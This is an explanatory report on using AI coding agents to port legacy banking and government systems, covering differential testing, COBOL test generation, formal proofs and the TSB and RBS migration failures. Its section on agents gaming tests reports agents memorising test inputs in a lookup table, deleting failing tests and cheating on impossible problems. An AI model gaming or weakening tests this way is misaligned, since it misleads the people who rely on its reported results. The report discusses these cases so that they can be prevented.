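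Orosz thinks a team needs three things to repeat what Bun did: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on models without knowing how well it will work. Banks and large agencies can afford the spending. Krieger's port suggests that the tests can be less robust if the old program still runs.

Sumner created Bun and could decide its future almost alone. *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* (Anderson, 2026) reports that days before the merge he was still saying there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out". Then the tests passed and he merged the rewrite. No bank employee could replace the bank's ledger on their own authority once the tests passed, however well they knew the code.

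The completed projects also didn't have to move records. Bun's users kept their own files, and anyone who disliked the new version could reinstall the old one. Volunteers tried test versions for three months before the stable release. A bank could similarly test new software on its employees' accounts first, but it can't ask millions of depositors to report wrong balances.

| Condition | Completed projects | Benefits agency | Bank |
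|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests, or an original that still runs | Yes | Mostly: the old system runs, but staff handle some cases by hand | Mostly: the old system runs, but engineers have to imitate its outside connections |
| One owner who knows the code and can approve the change | Yes for Bun and Ladybird; a small team elsewhere | No: lawmakers, program staff and IT each control a part | No: the few people who know the code can't approve its replacement |
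| No data to move | Yes | No, unless the new program can use the old database | No, unless the new program can use the old database |
| Easy reversal | Yes | Only until the new system starts making payments | Only until the new system starts recording transactions |
| Users who can put up with some bugs | Yes | No: a missed payment can leave someone without rent money | Partly: staff accounts can go first, but customers' balances have to be right |

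## Testing that the new system behaves like the old one

Bun's agents had 60,624 tests to work against. A bank's ledger software rarely has anything comparable, because most old business software was written before automated testing spread around 2000. The original programmers usually checked a change by running the job on a sample file and reading the printout, and often nobody kept the sample. Batch programs are also awkward to test on their own, because each one needs files from earlier jobs, a database, and replies from other systems.

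A test also needs a right answer to compare with, and programmers call whatever supplies that answer a test oracle. A crash is obviously wrong, but an incorrect fee of $12 can look as plausible as the correct fee of $15. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with mistakes of this kind, which break a program's unwritten rules but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. A port largely avoids the problem because the old program can serve as the oracle. As long as the old program still runs, testers can check the new system's fee against it without knowing why the fee is $15.

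### Running both programs on the same inputs

Differential testing means running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the results. To test a bank's nightly interest job this way, engineers first save everything the job reads on one night: the accounts, the interest rates, the date and any replies from other systems. They also copy the database as it stood before the run.

Next they replace the outside systems with stand-ins that play back the saved replies. This gives both programs the same replies and prevents a test payment from reaching a real card network. Each program runs from its own fresh copy of the database. A tool then compares the files the programs wrote, the records they changed and the requests they sent, because a program could print the right balance in a report but store the wrong one.

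Some differences are harmless. The two runs will print different times on their reports, and the new database may return rows in a different order. Engineers write rules telling the comparison tool to ignore these differences, but each rule can hide a real fault. For example, row order may not matter to a customer, but the next job in the chain may need the accounts in sequence.

A person or an agent then has to explain each remaining difference. One wrong rounding rule can change half a million balances, so it helps to group the differences by cause. The fault may be in the new program or in one of the stand-ins. Sometimes the old program is wrong and the new one has corrected it by accident, so the bank has to decide which behavior it wants.

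Using real records raises privacy problems. Banks often mask customer data before testing, which is harmless for names but can remove the unusual dates and amounts that make good tests. A bank can instead run the comparison inside its own network and show the agents only the fields that differ.

### Getting COBOL to run where agents work

Coding agents usually work on Linux machines, which lack the mainframe's supporting software, so they can read a mainframe COBOL program but usually can't run it. Cognition's *How Devin Is Modernizing COBOL at Fortune 500 Companies* (2026) calls this the most critical problem, since agents depend on trying things and seeing what happens.

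One solution is to record what the program does on the mainframe. Cognition describes a carmaker that wanted to move a 25,000-line customs workflow to Python. The carmaker gave the agent recorded inputs and outputs, and the agent revised its Python version until the outputs matched. The job took months and cut migration costs by an estimated 73%, according to Cognition, which sells the agent. But the agent has the old program's outputs only for the recorded cases. If no recorded shipment had a declared value of zero, the agent can't find out how the old program would handle one that did.

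A team can also compile the COBOL for Linux, using a compiler such as the free GnuCOBOL, and write stand-ins for the mainframe's databases and other services. The agent can then test the program with any input. But the copy may behave differently from the original. For example, letters sort before digits in the mainframe's character code, EBCDIC, but after them in the code most other computers use, so a job could sort accounts A12 and 912 in opposite orders on the two machines.

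The most faithful option is to let agents submit jobs to a test area on the mainframe itself, but this costs more per run and the bank's security staff have to agree to it. A sensible compromise is to let agents run thousands of tests on the Linux copy and then repeat the final set on the mainframe. Repeating them would also show where the copy behaves differently from the mainframe.

### The Locksmith Loop

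American Express has tested the Linux approach. In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe the Locksmith Loop, a method that creates test cases for COBOL programs that have few. They measured progress by branch coverage, the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests have triggered. For example, an instruction to charge a fee if the balance is below zero has two outcomes, so the tests need one account that is overdrawn and one that isn't.

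Conventional software translated the COBOL by fixed rules, turning each paragraph (a named block of code) into a Java method. Another tool produced a version of the COBOL that could run outside the mainframe, with stand-ins for files, databases and other programs.

The loop starts with a search for inputs, in which six algorithms propose combinations of records, starting values and replies from the stand-ins. One includes every pair of values for any two fields at least once, because many COBOL conditions depend on two fields, such as the type of account and whether its balance is negative. Another spreads amounts across their whole range. A third favors values that tend to reach new branches. The search pauses when two rounds in a row find nothing new. All six algorithms stopped finding new branches at totals within two or three of each other, so a longer search would probably not have helped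 much.

The search couldn't reach the remaining code because it couldn't satisfy the conditions for running it. For example, a COBOL paragraph might run only if the database returned a certain status after an earlier step had set a switch. An AI agent then proposed a way to reach the code, such as supplying the status directly or calling the paragraph from elsewhere in the program. The tools made the same change to the COBOL and the Java, and the search resumed from the newly reached code.

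A fixed program, the Parity Gate, decided whether to keep each change. It compared which paragraphs the two versions had entered, the requests they had made to outside systems and the order of those requests, and the values they held at the end. The gate kept a change only if it increased coverage and the two versions still matched. When they differed, the agent could propose repairs to the translator, but the gate decided whether to accept them.

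| Program | Lines of COBOL | Branches covered | Paragraphs reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-source program | 430 | 60 of 62 (96.8%) | 16 of 16 |
| Medium open-source program | 924 | 108 of 146 (74.0%) | 24 of 25 |
| Internal American Express program | 4,114 | 397 of 432 (91.90%) | 135 of 142 |

On the internal program, the search alone reached 110 paragraphs and the agent's changes added 25. After the loop repaired the faults it found, the Java matched the COBOL in all 166 tests. The loop ran without human help on this program but needed some on the medium one. In their abstract, Ferenczi and colleagues call coverage of both open-source programs "nearly complete", which is true of the medium program's paragraphs but not of its branches.

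The method tests one batch program at a time, so it leaves out the links between hundreds of nightly jobs and everything that happens in a live transaction system. It also relies on the stand-ins. If a stand-in returns a blank record where the real database would return an error code, both versions may handle the blank record the same way, and the test won't show what the new one does with the error. When the agent's change jumps directly to a paragraph, the test skips the conditions that normally determine whether that paragraph runs. The tests on the internal program used only 101 of the 146 direct routes between paragraphs.

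The two versions can also both be wrong in the same way. If the COBOL program has been overcharging customers for years, a Java version that overcharges them by the same amount will pass the tests. Ferenczi and colleagues accept this because they are aiming for compatibility, and because some faulty behavior has over the years become part of how a system works. They don't claim that the tests are enough to approve a migration.

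### Planting faults to test the tests

In a follow-up from American Express, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026) applied a revised method to a program of 33,429 lines. Their agent found conditions that triggered a branch when its COBOL paragraph ran alone, then worked backward to inputs that would produce those conditions from the program's normal starting point. This replaced the earlier method of changing programs to reach blocked code. A test counted only if it gave the same result twice.

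This produced 849 tests, which covered 78.1% of the branches. The first 50 covered 47.8%, and the last 449 raised coverage by only about ten percentage points. The work exposed 61 faults in the Java code and eight in the test setup. By the end, the two versions matched on every test, and a full run took about 12 minutes.

The researchers then planted 450 faults in the Java code, one at a time, and the tests caught 214 of them, or 47.6%. The table covers only the 379 faults in code that the tests reached.

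| Planted fault | Reached | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a write to a file | 43 | 43 |
| Deleted a call to a paragraph | 40 | 40 |
| Reversed a condition | 42 | 39 |
| Deleted an assignment of a value | 38 | 26 |
| Changed a comparison, such as "less than" | 43 | 22 |
| Misplaced a field that shares memory with another | 19 | 6 |
| Read the wrong entry in a table, off by one | 37 | 11 |
| Swapped AND and OR | 45 | 13 |
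| Changed the sign of a packed decimal | 37 | 6 |
| Changed rounding or precision | 35 | 0 |

The tests caught none of the 45 planted rounding faults, though they ran 35 of the altered lines. An account with $1,000.00 at 0.01% a day earns exactly 10 cents under any rounding rule, so a test with that balance runs the calculation without checking the rounding. A balance of $1,250.00 would reveal the fault because it earns 12.5 cents, which has to be rounded.

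Ferenczi and colleagues examined 32 of the faults that the tests missed. Six did not change the program's behavior, and the other 26 could be exposed only by input values that were missing from every test that reached that code. So branch coverage is a poor measure of how well the tests check arithmetic. Real records are much better for checking arithmetic, because balances are rarely round numbers and even one night's interest run would expose a common rounding mistake. Invented tests are better at reaching code that seldom runs, so a bank should use both. It can also plant faults of its own to find out what its tests would miss.

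### How much a clean test is worth

Suppose a bank replays *n* real transactions through both systems and finds no differences. If the new system gets a share *p* of transactions wrong, and the cases are independent, the chance that all *n* come out right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

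Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With three million clean cases, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million. If it handles 100 million transactions a month, that rate still allows up to 100 errors a month. To lower that limit to one error a month, it would need 300 million clean cases, or three months of traffic. Replaying that many is feasible for a large bank if it has kept the inputs.

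The formula works only if the test cases resemble the work the system will do. American Express's 849 clean tests don't establish that the error rate is below 3/849, or 0.35%, because the agent chose those cases to reach particular branches. The count of clean tests also starts again after a repair. If programmers keep repairing the program and rerunning the same three million transactions until every difference disappears, they have fitted the program to those transactions and need new ones to estimate the error rate.

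Rare events are harder to test. Three million transactions from one week in March include no year-end closing and no February 29, and adding more from the same week doesn't help. Confidence in year-end processing depends on how many year-ends the bank has tested. Even after ten without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a failure at the next is about 26%. Tests can also miss rules that apply only to unusual customers. A rule that applies to one transaction in ten million has a 74% chance of not appearing among three million, yet at this bank it would affect about ten transactions a month.

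Engineers can deal with much of this by choosing test cases deliberately. They can set the test machines' clocks to December 31 or February 29, run both programs, and use the old one's output as the correct answer, without waiting for those dates. A routine that depends only on the date is even easier to test, because a computer can try all of the roughly 73,000 days in two centuries. The bank can also test several thousand transactions of each type, however rare the type is. Running both systems in parallel on live transactions adds new cases, but it covers only one year-end per year.

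### Agents that game the tests

An agent told to make every test pass may do so without building a working program. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this by giving agents a written specification and visible tests that check features separately, then running hidden tests that combine those features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. One agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs instead.

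Agents can also weaken the tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists cases where the model deleted failing tests instead of fixing the code. On programming problems designed to be impossible, the model cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when told not to. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, but a port can easily contain impossible tests by accident. For example, a correct program can't reproduce a recorded output that includes the time of day. Agents need a way to report such a test as faulty, or they will have a reason to cheat.

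It is easier to stop agents from passing tests by memorization in a port than in most programming work, because the team can run the old program on any new input to get the expected output. The team can therefore generate fresh inputs for each run, which makes memorizing the old ones useless. It can also hide some of the recorded transactions from the agents, as Li and colleagues did with all their tests. Those transactions can serve as the independent sample that the rule of three requires, as long as the agents never see the results in detail.

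The agents should not be able to edit the tests, the recorded answers or the rules about which differences to ignore. An added rule to ignore the last digit of every amount, for example, would hide all the rounding faults. The final tests should also run on a machine with no connection to the old system, which would expose wrappers that still call it, like the one Codex CLI wrote in Li and colleagues' early trial.

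### Proof instead of tests

A formal proof of equivalence would cover every possible input, including dates that fall on leap days. Engineers describe both programs mathematically, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step of an argument that the new program behaves like the old one. Such proofs used to take experts years. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make them common, because a model's invalid proofs do no harm if the checker rejects them all.

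*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) reports the result closest to what a port needs. A model translated 519 small C programs into Rust, and agents tried to write proofs that each translation kept the original's behavior. The agents succeeded for 486, averaging 23 minutes and about $3 per program. Two older tools, which check only some of the possible inputs, approved 158 and 147 of the same translations.

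The agents also reported 26 translations as wrong, but only three were. The other 23 reports involved inputs for which the C language doesn't define what should happen. One of the three errors appears only when a program receives a text more than four billion characters long, and the other two only when the computer runs out of memory. Ordinary tests would almost certainly have missed all three, though few users would have noticed them.

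These programs average 13 lines, so the proofs cost about 22 cents a line. At that rate, a proof for the 3.4 million lines in Kalohia's study would cost about $750,000, which a bank could easily afford. But the cost probably isn't proportional to length. The most expensive proof, for a program with three nested loops, took more than five hours and cost $44. Batch jobs are mostly loops over records, and *LLM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) says that *Trivet*, a system for proving that compilers preserve a program's behavior, can handle only certain kinds of loops.

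Agents have written proofs about much larger programs, but these usually establish less. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors for any input under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of the computer, and that the work took a few weeks. A payroll program could meet these conditions and still pay everyone the wrong amount. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, and about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. It also reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software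 zlib follows its published standard, which is closer to what a bank would want.

A proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, give an example in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). A model had to formalize a deliberately false claim, that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the false claim became provable. An agent trying to finish a proof could make a bank's calculation "correct" in the same way, for example by assuming that balances are never negative.

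This is less of a problem for ports than for new software because the old code can serve as the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes translating 1,276 statements from a textbook on formal proof, with the requirements for each translation derived automatically from the source. Models translated and verified 97% of the statements on their own. The company estimates that the verification alone would have taken people about two and a half years of work. People still have to check the proof's assumptions about inputs and its definition of "the same output".

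None of these proofs concerns COBOL. Kim and colleagues could compare C with Rust because compilers turn both into a common intermediate language that already had a mathematical description. A bank would need a similar description of its COBOL, its databases and CICS. Agents may be able to help write one. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents translate functions from the main Python interpreter into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and test each translation on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. By November they had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of the whole. Like a legacy system, Python has no precise written definition, so the interpreter's behavior is the standard.

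Proving that the translation rules are correct may be more practical than proving each translated program correct. *ForTress* (2026) does this for translating Fortran to Python. One proof covers every place where a rule applies, as long as the rule's conditions hold. This approach would also suit a translator like American Express's, which works by fixed rules too. For code that agents write freely, a bank could reasonably start with short proofs about its interest and fee calculations, because every test in the American Express study missed the rounding faults planted in such calculations. It could rely on differential testing for the rest.

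## Moving the data and switching over

Even after a new ledger has matched the old one in every test, the bank still has to copy millions of accounts into it, usually over a weekend, and then send it live payments. The British bank TSB did this in April 2018. It copied balances correctly, but for days many customers couldn't log in, make payments or get through on the phone.

### How TSB came to move everyone at once

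TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds's computer systems, under a contract that could last until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and hoped to save about £160 million a year by moving it to Sabadell's own platform, Proteo. Sabadell had moved seven other banks to Proteo but had never adapted it to the British market. Its IT subsidiary, Sabis, built a British version with 221 applications, only 69 of them from the existing Proteo, and relied on 85 suppliers. This history comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022). (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, regulates how British financial firms treat their customers.)

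Managers chose the date first and planned backward from it. In September 2017 they accepted that TSB would miss its November target. Nine days later, almost a month before they finished a new plan, the bank announced that it would switch in the first quarter of 2018. A consultancy had calculated that at the current pace user acceptance tests would last until May, or until the end of February if TSB cut the number of tests. The new plan had most of them finishing by the end of December, but they finished in April.

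TSB moved some services early, including its ATMs, but it moved nearly all of its customers' records in one weekend. In evidence to Parliament, TSB called this a "phased migration", though only the services moved in phases. TSB decided against moving customers in stages because that would have cost more and it believed Lloyds would resist. A customer whose current account had moved before their mortgage also couldn't have seen both in one place. The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB hired to investigate, agreed that a single move is the fastest, cheapest and least complex option. But it found that nobody had shown the board the full range of alternatives, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*.

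TSB also could not switch back. It had to give up its right to a copy of the Lloyds systems before the switch, and its old service would shut down soon after the data moved.

### What customers experienced

On Sunday, April 22, TSB's managers approved the final step at about 1 p.m., and the mobile app went live at 6:45. About 40 customers soon reported that they could see other people's finances, so TSB shut down online banking at 7. The fault had given 440 people online access to the accounts of customers they were linked to, such as through a power of attorney.

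Online banking came back at 2 a.m. On Monday customers tried to log in about 900,000 times. Only about one attempt in ten worked on the website, and between 65% and 80% worked in the app. Roughly half of the payments that people attempted online failed. Customers phoned instead, but a configuration error had left TSB with about a quarter of its planned phone lines. Callers who reached the queue waited around 90 minutes, and 70% of them hung up. Others went to a branch, where card readers, check readers and printers were failing. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) adds that the problems reached all 550 branches. (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness.)

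Online banking improved a lot on Thursday, but TSB did not operate normally again until December 10. Up to 1.9 million customers had lost online access, according to Which?'s *TSB to pay out £115.8m to customers hit by IT crisis* (2018). Criminals exploited the confusion, and fraud attacks peaked at 70 times their usual level, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*.

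The bank received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress, most often in payments of £150. In its annual results, TSB (2019) put the total cost at £330.2 million, including fraud losses, waived fees and extra staff and advisers. It expected to recover £153 million of this from Sabis, but Sabadell owned both companies, so the payment would only move the loss within the group. About 80,000 customers switched to other banks that year, up from 50,000 the year before.

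In 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA also fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023.

### Which faults were in the code

The FCA traces the technical problems mainly to configuration, capacity and coding. In its response to Slaughter and May's review, TSB (2019) names one configuration fault as a key cause of the disruption.

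TSB ran two data centers at once so that either could take over if the other failed. A device called a load balancer sent each customer to one center, where they had to stay for the whole session because the other center had no session for them. But the centers sent their login checks back through the load balancer, which sometimes passed them to the wrong center. The customer then saw a message such as "your session has expired".

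Sabis had tested online banking under heavy load in only one of the centers. With only one center, every request goes to the right place, so the test could not have revealed the fault. TSB had originally decided to test both, but its ATMs were already running on the new platform, and a full test would have put them out of service for three or four hours. TSB accepted Sabis's proposal to test one center and assumed the other was identical. The managers involved considered this a purely technical matter and did not take it to the board.

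The table sorts the main faults by type. The FCA doesn't say which problems came from code, so the first row is partly a guess.

| Type | What went wrong | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Linked customers saw each other's accounts, and the branch program crashed | Tests with unusual account permissions and real branch equipment |
| Infrastructure | The data centers mishandled logins, and most of the phone lines were unavailable | A full-load test using both centers and all the phone lines |
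| Suppliers | Sabis and its suppliers sent letters about readiness that were partly statements of intention | Results of completed tests |
| The decision to go ahead | TSB dropped a planned round of retesting and had incident guides for only the first 48 hours | Conditions for going live that managers couldn't relax to meet the date |

Better code would have fixed only the first row. The board had too little evidence for its decision, even though its main document was 972 pages long. When it met on April 18, eight areas of "must-have" functionality still had to pass their tests or get a workaround. Slaughter and May found that the system went live with more than 2,000 defects and that the board had heard about only 800, according to BBC News.

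Abarca had vouched for Sabis in a single paragraph of that document, relying on Sabis's letter. Before joining TSB, he had been chief executive of Sabis's Spanish company. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) faults him for relying too heavily on the letter without investigating further, but also credits him with a large part in the 2017 decision to postpone the switch.

TSB's board rejects parts of the Slaughter and May review and says the evidence it saw suggested that the bank was ready. Paul Pester, the chief executive at the time, told BBC News that he and the board would never have gone ahead if they had known about the shortcut in testing. This is a fair defense on the login fault but a weaker one on the rest. The board knew it couldn't go back, which was reason enough to prepare for a failure lasting more than two days.

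### Moving the records

TSB did much better with the data. Its method, as the FCA describes it, is close to standard practice. The team lists every source of data in the old system and decides where each field belongs in the new one. It cleans up the records and removes duplicates. It then writes programs to extract, convert and load the data, and rehearses the whole sequence until it fits into a weekend.

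Mapping the data depends on knowing what old values mean. Suppose account type 7 meant "Christmas savings club" until 1994, when the bank closed the club and reused the number for student accounts. A few club accounts remain. A conversion program that treats every 7 as a student account will give those accounts student overdrafts. An analyst can find them by checking opening dates, but only after suspecting that the number has two meanings.

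After loading the data, the team reconciles it with the original. It first compares the number of accounts and the total of all balances. These checks are quick but can miss errors that cancel out. For example, if the conversion swaps two customers' balances, the count and the total still match. So the team also has to compare every account individually, including details other than the balance, such as interest the old system has calculated but not yet paid. If the conversion drops £1.87 of that interest from an account, the balance will still match on cutover day but will be too low when the interest is paid at the end of the month.

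TSB moved 1.3 billion customer records, according to Which?, and the bank says it transferred every account "to the penny". The FCA and the PRA call the data migration successful. Even so, some customers saw wrong past balances or missing transactions, and details of business customers' earlier debit card payments were unavailable everywhere. Many of these problems were probably display faults, but customers had no way to know that.

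### Running both systems side by side

In a parallel run, the old system keeps doing the real work while the new one processes a copy of it. Engineers block the new system's outgoing payments and letters so nobody gets paid twice. Each morning the team compares the results and explains the differences.

Unlike replaying saved transactions, this includes tonight's late files and the corrections staff make by hand. It also costs more, and clerks who type in data may have to type it twice.

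A parallel run should include at least one month-end, when the bank pays interest and charges fees. A benefits agency would also want it to cover the annual increase in payments, and a tax authority would want it to cover a full filing season. Engineers can test the calculations for these events ahead of time, but they can't test whether staff will cope with a week of year-end corrections on unfamiliar screens.

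A parallel run of the ledger alone would not have prevented TSB's failure, because the ledger worked correctly. The team would also have had to copy customers' login traffic at full volume through both data centers.

### One weekend or several waves

The alternative to a single cutover is phased replacement, which moves one function or group of customers at a time. Programmers also call it the strangler fig pattern, after a plant that grows around a tree and gradually replaces it.

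| | Single cutover | Phased replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lower if it works | Higher, because the bank runs both systems and links them |
| Duration | One weekend, after long preparation | Months or years |
| Exposure | Every customer at once | One group at a time, at first a small one |
| Keeping the systems in agreement | Only until the switch, or for as long as the bank wants a way back | Until the last group has moved |
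| Rollback | Hard, and sometimes impossible | Easier while the groups are small and the old system is still running |

Much of the extra cost of moving accounts in phases comes from keeping the two systems in agreement. Suppose a tenant's account has moved and the landlord's hasn't. When the tenant pays rent, the new system has to deduct the money and the old one has to credit it. If the link fails halfway, the money has left the tenant's account without reaching the landlord's. If the system then sends the payment again, the landlord may get it twice. So engineers assign each account to only one system at a time, give every payment a unique number so the receiving system can reject repeats, and compare totals every night. Programmers also have to update both systems whenever a tax rule changes.

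TSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how long a delay would have been worth accepting to reduce the risk of failure. The failure cost £330.2 million, or about two years of savings at £160 million a year. If managers had put the chance of such a failure at one in four beforehand, the expected loss would have been about £83 million, or six months of savings. On those assumptions, a phased move that removed most of the risk would have been worth a delay of several months, though the cost of linking the two platforms would have offset part of the benefit.

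Phasing works only if the groups get large enough to reveal problems. TSB had tried the platform on more than 1,600 employees, and Slaughter and May concluded that the trials were too small. A fault that appears only when 100,000 people log in will not show up when a bank moves 2,000 staff. If the bank next moves 50,000 people and then 500,000, it could find the fault when it affects half a million customers instead of five million.

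IBM, which TSB called in after the failure, described another bank's switch that went roughly this way. According to Computer Weekly, that bank ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed what had gone wrong. It then opened the new system to the project's members, staff, selected customers and new customers, and moved its existing customers last. As TSB points out in Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*, IBM wrote its report after only three days at TSB. IBM's findings about TSB were therefore preliminary, but the sequence is still a good one.

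The bank also has to act on what it learns from the early groups. Some of the services that TSB moved first had outages or recovered slowly from faults. The PRA found that TSB treated these problems as expected dips and assumed that the platform would mature before the main switch, when it should have asked whether Sabis was ready.

### Going back

An attempt to reverse an upgrade can itself cause a failure, as it did at the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) group in June 2012. The group had upgraded the batch scheduler, the program that starts the nightly jobs in the right order, for two of its banks, NatWest and Ulster Bank.

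The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) reports that engineers installed the new version on a Sunday. Monday's run went badly, although staff completed it by entering commands by hand. On Tuesday the engineers went back to the old version. They had tested going back from the standard new version but not from the patched one they had installed, which turned out to be incompatible with the old one. Many jobs disappeared from the queue. By Thursday Ulster Bank was more than a day behind, so one day's jobs started before the previous day's had finished, and the two sets interfered with each other.

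Most of NatWest's systems recovered in about a week, but Ulster Bank's took until July 10. The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers, and the group paid UK customers about £70.3 million in redress. The FCA fined the group £42 million and the PRA fined it another £14 million, according to the Bank of England's *PRA fines Royal Bank of Scotland, Natwest Bank and Ulster Bank* (2014). RBS later gave four of its banking businesses separate schedulers, so that one failure would be less likely to spread (RBS, 2014).

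The RBS engineers were only restoring software that the banks had been using three days earlier. Going back after switching ledgers is harder, because every payment since the switch exists only in the new system. A bank that switches on Sunday and goes back on Wednesday has to convert three days of payments and any new accounts into the old format, then post the payments in the right order.

The bank can prepare for this by sending every new transaction back to the old system from the first minute. The old ledger then stays up to date, and the bank can return to it for weeks. Someone has to write and test the code that converts new transactions to the old format before the switch. This method stops working once the bank sells products that the old system can't record, so managers should hold those products back until they are sure of the new system.

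They should also decide months ahead, before anyone is tired or committed to a date, on the conditions for going live and for going back to the old system. These conditions should be specific. One might be that both data centers together handle one and a half times the busiest hour's logins, and either one can handle the busiest hour alone. Another might be that two rehearsals in a row finish on time with every account reconciled. The deadline for going back depends on how long it takes to restore the old system. If that takes ten hours and branches open at 9 a.m. on Monday, somebody has to decide by 11 p.m. on Sunday.

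### What agents could shorten

None of the coding-agent projects described so far moved a large institution's live records, so there is little direct evidence of how agents perform in live cutovers. The table below is therefore a judgment based on what agents can do with code and logs.

| Step | What agents could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and mapping | Finding odd values, proposing a meaning for each field, writing the conversion programs | Staff decide doubtful cases, and some customers have to supply missing details |
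| Rehearsals | Setting up test systems, fixing conversion errors overnight | Copying the data at full size, and getting staff together for a realistic weekend |
| Reconciliation | Tracing thousands of differences to a few causes | Some errors appear only at month-end or year-end |
| Parallel run | Explaining each day's differences | At least one month-end, and possibly a full tax or benefit cycle |
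| Phased replacement | Writing the links between systems, making each rule change in both | Watching each group for a while before moving the next |
| Cutover and rollback | Diagnosing faults, writing and testing the reverse conversion | People approve changes to live systems, and the way back may close on a fixed date |

TSB's login fault is a good example of what agents could change. The bank did not check its suppliers' settings line by line, because the job was large and expensive and seemed unlikely to find an error. An agent could easily compare two data centers that are supposed to be identical, probably in hours and for very little money. TSB would still have needed its suppliers to hand over the settings.

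Faster diagnosis would have helped less. TSB brought in outside specialists on Wednesday, and online banking improved on Thursday after overnight fixes. Agents reading the logs from Sunday evening might have shortened the disruption by a few days. But they would need permission to change live systems, and RBS's experience is a reason to be careful about granting it, because a quick fix that looked reasonable caused most of the damage there.

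The larger gain from agents may be in safety. Banks choose a single cutover partly because temporary links between the old and new systems are expensive to build and are thrown away at the end. A reverse conversion, which moves data back to the old system, is also expensive, and banks hope never to use it. Agents make temporary code much cheaper, so a bank could afford to move in stages and keep a way back. The switch would then take longer than a single weekend, and a sensible bank might use much of the time it saved on coding to make the move safer.

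A bank often can't set its switchover date alone. TSB had to agree on a weekend with Lloyds and other organizations, and its October 2017 plan listed only three possible weekends, two in March and one in April. If a bank in that position has its software ready a week after one available weekend, it has to wait for the next, however quickly its coding agents work.

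## Regulators, contracts and outside parties

The main rules on bank technology in the UK, the EU and the United States require evidence that a bank can run a new ledger safely, but they set no fixed waiting period before the switch. Coding agents can help produce much of that evidence. Fixed delays come mostly from procurement law, contracts and the timetables of other organizations that have to change their own software.

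### What financial regulators ask for

The UK's operational resilience rules, in force since March 2022, require a bank to set an impact tolerance for each important service its customers depend on, such as making payments. The tolerance is the longest disruption the bank could allow before the harm became intolerable. The bank also maps the people, systems and suppliers behind each service and tests whether it could stay within the limit in severe but plausible scenarios. A bank that replaces its ledger has to redo much of this work. Agents could update the map from code and configuration files and run failure tests overnight, but the board still has to approve the assessment.

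The UK also holds named executives responsible. A regulator can fine the executive in charge of technology for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, as the PRA did with TSB's chief information officer. An executive who approves agent-written code therefore needs evidence that would still look reasonable after a failure. An agent's statement that the work is finished is no better evidence than the letter TSB accepted from Sabis.

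The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is more specific about old software. Most financial firms must assess the risks of their legacy systems at least once a year, and before and after connecting them to new technology. They have to record, test, approve and verify every change. The people who approve a change must be independent of those who requested or made it. Clearing houses and securities depositories also have to check for vulnerabilities before they deploy software that supports a critical function, and agents can run such checks many times a day.

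Bank examiners in the United States use a handbook from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a body of bank regulators, to review project plans, test results, data conversion and the bank's oversight of suppliers. A bank doesn't generally need permission to change its core system. It must notify its regulator of certain service contracts, but can do so up to 30 days after signing the contract or starting the service.

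### Buying and authorizing a government system

For most large contracts, a US federal agency has to announce the purchase 15 days before it requests bids and then give companies 30 days to respond, though it can move faster for commercial products. A company that loses can protest to GAO, which has up to 100 days to decide, and a prompt protest usually stops work on the contract until then. These periods can add 145 days to the time officials spend writing requirements and comparing bids.

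An agency could avoid some of this by having its own engineers port the system with AI agents, since buying access to a model is a much smaller purchase than hiring a contractor for the whole job. But it would need engineers who know the old system, and some agencies, such as the IRS, have recently lost many of their technical staff.

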